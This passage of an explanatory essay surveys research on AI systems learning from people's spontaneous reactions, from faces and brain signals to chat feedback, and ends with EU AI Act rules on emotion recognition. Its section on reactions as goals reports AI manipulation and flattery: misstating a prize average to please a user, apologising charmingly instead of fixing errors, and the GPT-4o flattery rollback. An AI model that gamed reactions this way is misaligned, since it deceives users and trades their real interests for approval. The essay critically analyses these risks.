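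If a wrong guess causes Maya five times as much trouble as answering a question, the robot should ask whenever its best guess has more than a one-in-five chance of being wrong. It should therefore ask about the coffee but not the tomato juice. Some people also prefer to give explicit signals. In *Control Without Control* (2026), a study of assistive robots that respond to users' natural behaviour, some users felt that a feeding robot moved on only when they were ready for the next bite. Others felt in control only if they could signal on purpose, and one complained of having to come "up with something" to delay the robot.

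### Systems that learn from spontaneous reactions

Early systems that learned from facial expressions mostly relied on people making them deliberately to teach the system. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead used spontaneous expressions. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi earn 6 points for picking up a passenger and lose 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. Participants' pay depended on the taxi's score, so the researchers knew which outcomes they wanted. Participants were told only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

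A neural network learned to predict from a viewer's face and head movements which of the three events had just happened. The method then used Bayes' rule to find the ranking of the events that best explained a viewer's reactions. On recordings held out from training, it ranked the events significantly better than chance. Six of the researchers tried the same task by eye, and only one did significantly better than chance.

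The network then guided a taxi in real time while ten new people watched. In nine of the ten sessions, the taxi earned more than it would have by moving at random. Without further training on the new task, the network also helped rank a robot arm's attempts at sorting rubbish. Averaged over viewers, its ranking of eight attempts had a Kendall's tau of 0.70 with the true one. But these viewers had a cash stake in the result and nothing else to look at. The network also predicted points directly from faces, without inferring what viewers expected, so a surprised face could mislead it.

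Brain signals raise the same problem. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles, using brain signals that appear when someone notices a mistake. They replayed recordings from 12 people who had watched a real robot behave unexpectedly. Late in training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 54% with a detailed reward designed by engineers and 0% when it was rewarded only for finishing and penalised for collisions. Results varied widely between runs, and the study didn't compare the brain signals with button presses or ratings. A signal that something was unexpected also doesn't show that the person disliked it.

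With ordinary webcams, performance can be close to chance. In the *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026), teams had to tell from viewers' faces whether they were watching a video of a failure. The organisers' baseline scored 0.504 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. It mostly answered "failure", which was correct for 87% of the clips. In a second task, teams had to tell whether viewers expected an action to end badly before they saw the result. The baseline scored 0.564, where chance is again 0.5. Three teams submitted valid models, and each beat a baseline on at least one task.

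*What you reward is what you learn* (Song, Okafuji and colleagues, 2026) offers a comparison with explicit feedback. A small robot gave directions to shoppers in a Japanese mall for 12 days, over more than 1,400 encounters. It tried six speaking styles, combining three speeds with short or detailed answers, and gradually favoured those that had succeeded. The researchers defined success in three ways: a shopper rating of at least 6 out of 7, a conversation that ended with thanks or a goodbye, or one that lasted at least two turns.

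| What counted as success | Style the robot used most | Style with the highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| High rating | Normal speed, detailed | Normal speed, concise (63.3%) |
| Thanks or goodbye | Normal speed, concise | Normal speed, concise (39.2%) |
| At least two turns | Slow, concise | Fast, detailed (59.8%) |

Fast, detailed speech kept 70 of 117 conversations going for two turns, but none of the eight people who heard it under the thanks-or-goodbye rule ended with thanks or a goodbye. That is a small sample, and different shoppers took part under each rule. Still, a conversation may run long only because the shopper didn't understand the first answer. Ratings are imperfect too. The researchers required a rating of 6 for success because shoppers in their earlier studies had rated robots so generously that counting a 5 would have made most encounters successes.

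Chatbots can learn what people want from their next message. A user who replies "Could you label the y-axis?" reveals both that the first chart fell short and what they wanted. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, nearly all negative. They then had a stronger model rewrite the replies that had drawn complaints, with or without seeing the complaint, and trained smaller models on the results. Using the complaint helped in three of four comparisons on short test questions but hurt in all four on longer, harder ones. The researchers suggest that hard questions already state what the user wants, so training a model to guess at unspoken wishes may make it follow instructions less closely.

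Dissatisfaction is harder to detect when users don't complain. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, used messages whose writers had reported whether they were dissatisfied, and 17.8% were. The best method scored up to 15 percentage points higher than the 17.8% expected from guessing. Comparing a message with the same user's previous one seemed to help.

Some messages don't show how the user feels. The labelling instructions in *WildReward* (2026) class "Okay, next question" as unclear, but allow the labeller to mark it as positive or negative after judging the chatbot's answer. This fills gaps in the data with the labeller's opinion of the answer, which may differ from the user's.

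### Choosing events to produce a feeling

A model that predicts how Maya will feel about each possible event can also be used to choose an event that produces a particular feeling. Chen and colleagues tested whether people do this, using the model of Split or Steal. The model predicts how strongly a player would feel the target emotion after each possible change to the game. It then picks a change using the same noisy rule that the maze walkers follow, where the value of each option is the predicted strength of the emotion.

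Suppose Maya and Leo have both split, and someone wants Maya to feel guilty. That person may switch Maya's choice, switch Leo's, or change neither. To use invented numbers, if the model predicts guilt of 0.7 when Maya steals from Leo and 0.1 otherwise, then with β = 5 it switches her choice 91% of the time.

In the first experiment, 300 people chose among these three options for 20 emotions. The correlation between the model's probabilities and how often people chose each option was 0.86, compared with 0.46 for a version that considered only money. In the second, 250 people designed a game from scratch, and the correlation for the players' choices was 0.78, compared with 0.16 for the money-only version. The researchers had fixed β after the first experiment, so the second was a fair test of the model on a new task. The model's main failure was in predicting the size of the pot. People almost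 always chose a large one, whatever the emotion, while the model often gave large and small pots about equal probability.

People in these experiments could change only the game. Chen and colleagues suggest also testing changes to players' beliefs and desires. Outside the lab, someone who wants Maya to look pleased can also change what she expects.

### When the reaction becomes the goal

A system rewarded for pleased faces can earn that reward by misleading people as well as by giving them what they want. Suppose an assistant tells Maya that a wheel with prizes of $25, $60 and $100 pays $40 on average, when the true average is about $62. According to the equation for observers' judgements, she will be about half a point happier with $60 than if she had been told the correct average. Players' own reports show an effect in the same direction. Raising the prize by $7 would make her equally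 happy, but by misleading her the assistant avoids paying for the increase.

In Hong and colleagues' second study, a robot brought 40 people materials for filling bags of sweets but was made to stop too far away. It then apologised, either in fixed words or in words that Gemini had adapted to the person's apparent emotion. To someone who was laughing it said, "What a wonderful laugh!" Thirty-one of the 40 preferred the adapted apology, though the interviewers had called it "the emotion-aware apology", which may have encouraged that answer. Whichever apology people heard, they trusted the robot less than after a delivery without errors. One person explained that it had "failed twice". A system trained on people's preferences would therefore learn to apologise better, but training it on their trust would give it more reason to learn to stop closer.

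Praise can also reward the wrong behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised chatbots for answering questions they should have refused. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

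Several systems for training emotional-support chatbots base much of the reward on the user's feelings. *MICA* (2026) rewards the chatbot at each turn for moving the user's emotional state closer to a target. The scoring guide in *PERM* (2026) describes replies by how an imagined user would react, from indifference to "I'm actually tearing up a bit". Changing the user's feelings may be the right aim when they want to feel less alone. But if Maya writes that her landlord is evicting her, she may need to know her rights, and a warm reply could score highly without mentioning them.

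One remedy is to infer what the person needs before judging the reply. In *Echo-N1* (2025), a language model builds a profile of the user from the conversation, then checks whether its planned reply fits. The check protects the user only if the profile is right. If the model wrongly infers that Maya mainly needs comfort, it will approve its own comforting reply.

A system could also discount reactions that it has influenced. A smile after a charming apology would then count for as little as Maya's polite smile at an unwanted scarf. This requires an accurate estimate of how much the system's words affect people's expressions. If it underestimates a trick's effect, the system will still be rewarded for the trick and will tend to learn it during training.

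Designers can combine reactions with other evidence, as Kim and colleagues did by adding rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions. This works when success is easy to measure, as with a can on a table, but less well for advice, which may take months to prove right or wrong.

Asking for consent protects people but may make the data less reliable. Cui and colleagues warn that someone could record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without permission and use them to make the messages more persuasive. They also point out that people who know a system is learning from their faces may perform for it. For example, if a hospital robot learns to avoid people who scowl, some people could scowl on purpose to make it give way to them.

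### What the law allows

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's preamble justifies the ban partly by such systems' limited reliability and lack of specificity, the same weaknesses Barrett and colleagues found in the link between faces and feelings. It also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education.

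Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices, posture or the way someone types. It forbids a call centre from using such software to track its employees' emotions, but not its customers'. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, so a system may check whether a driver is tired.

An employer who used Hong and colleagues' robot to read its staff's faces would probably break the ban, because improving the robot's apologies is not a safety purpose. A shop could use the same robot with customers, but the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk, and the shop would have to tell customers that the robot was reading their emotions. A system like EMPATHIC is harder to classify because it infers rewards from faces without naming an emotion. But the Act's preamble lists satisfaction as an emotion, and such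 a system detects something close to satisfaction. The ban would not cover a chatbot that inferred employees' frustration only from the wording of their messages.
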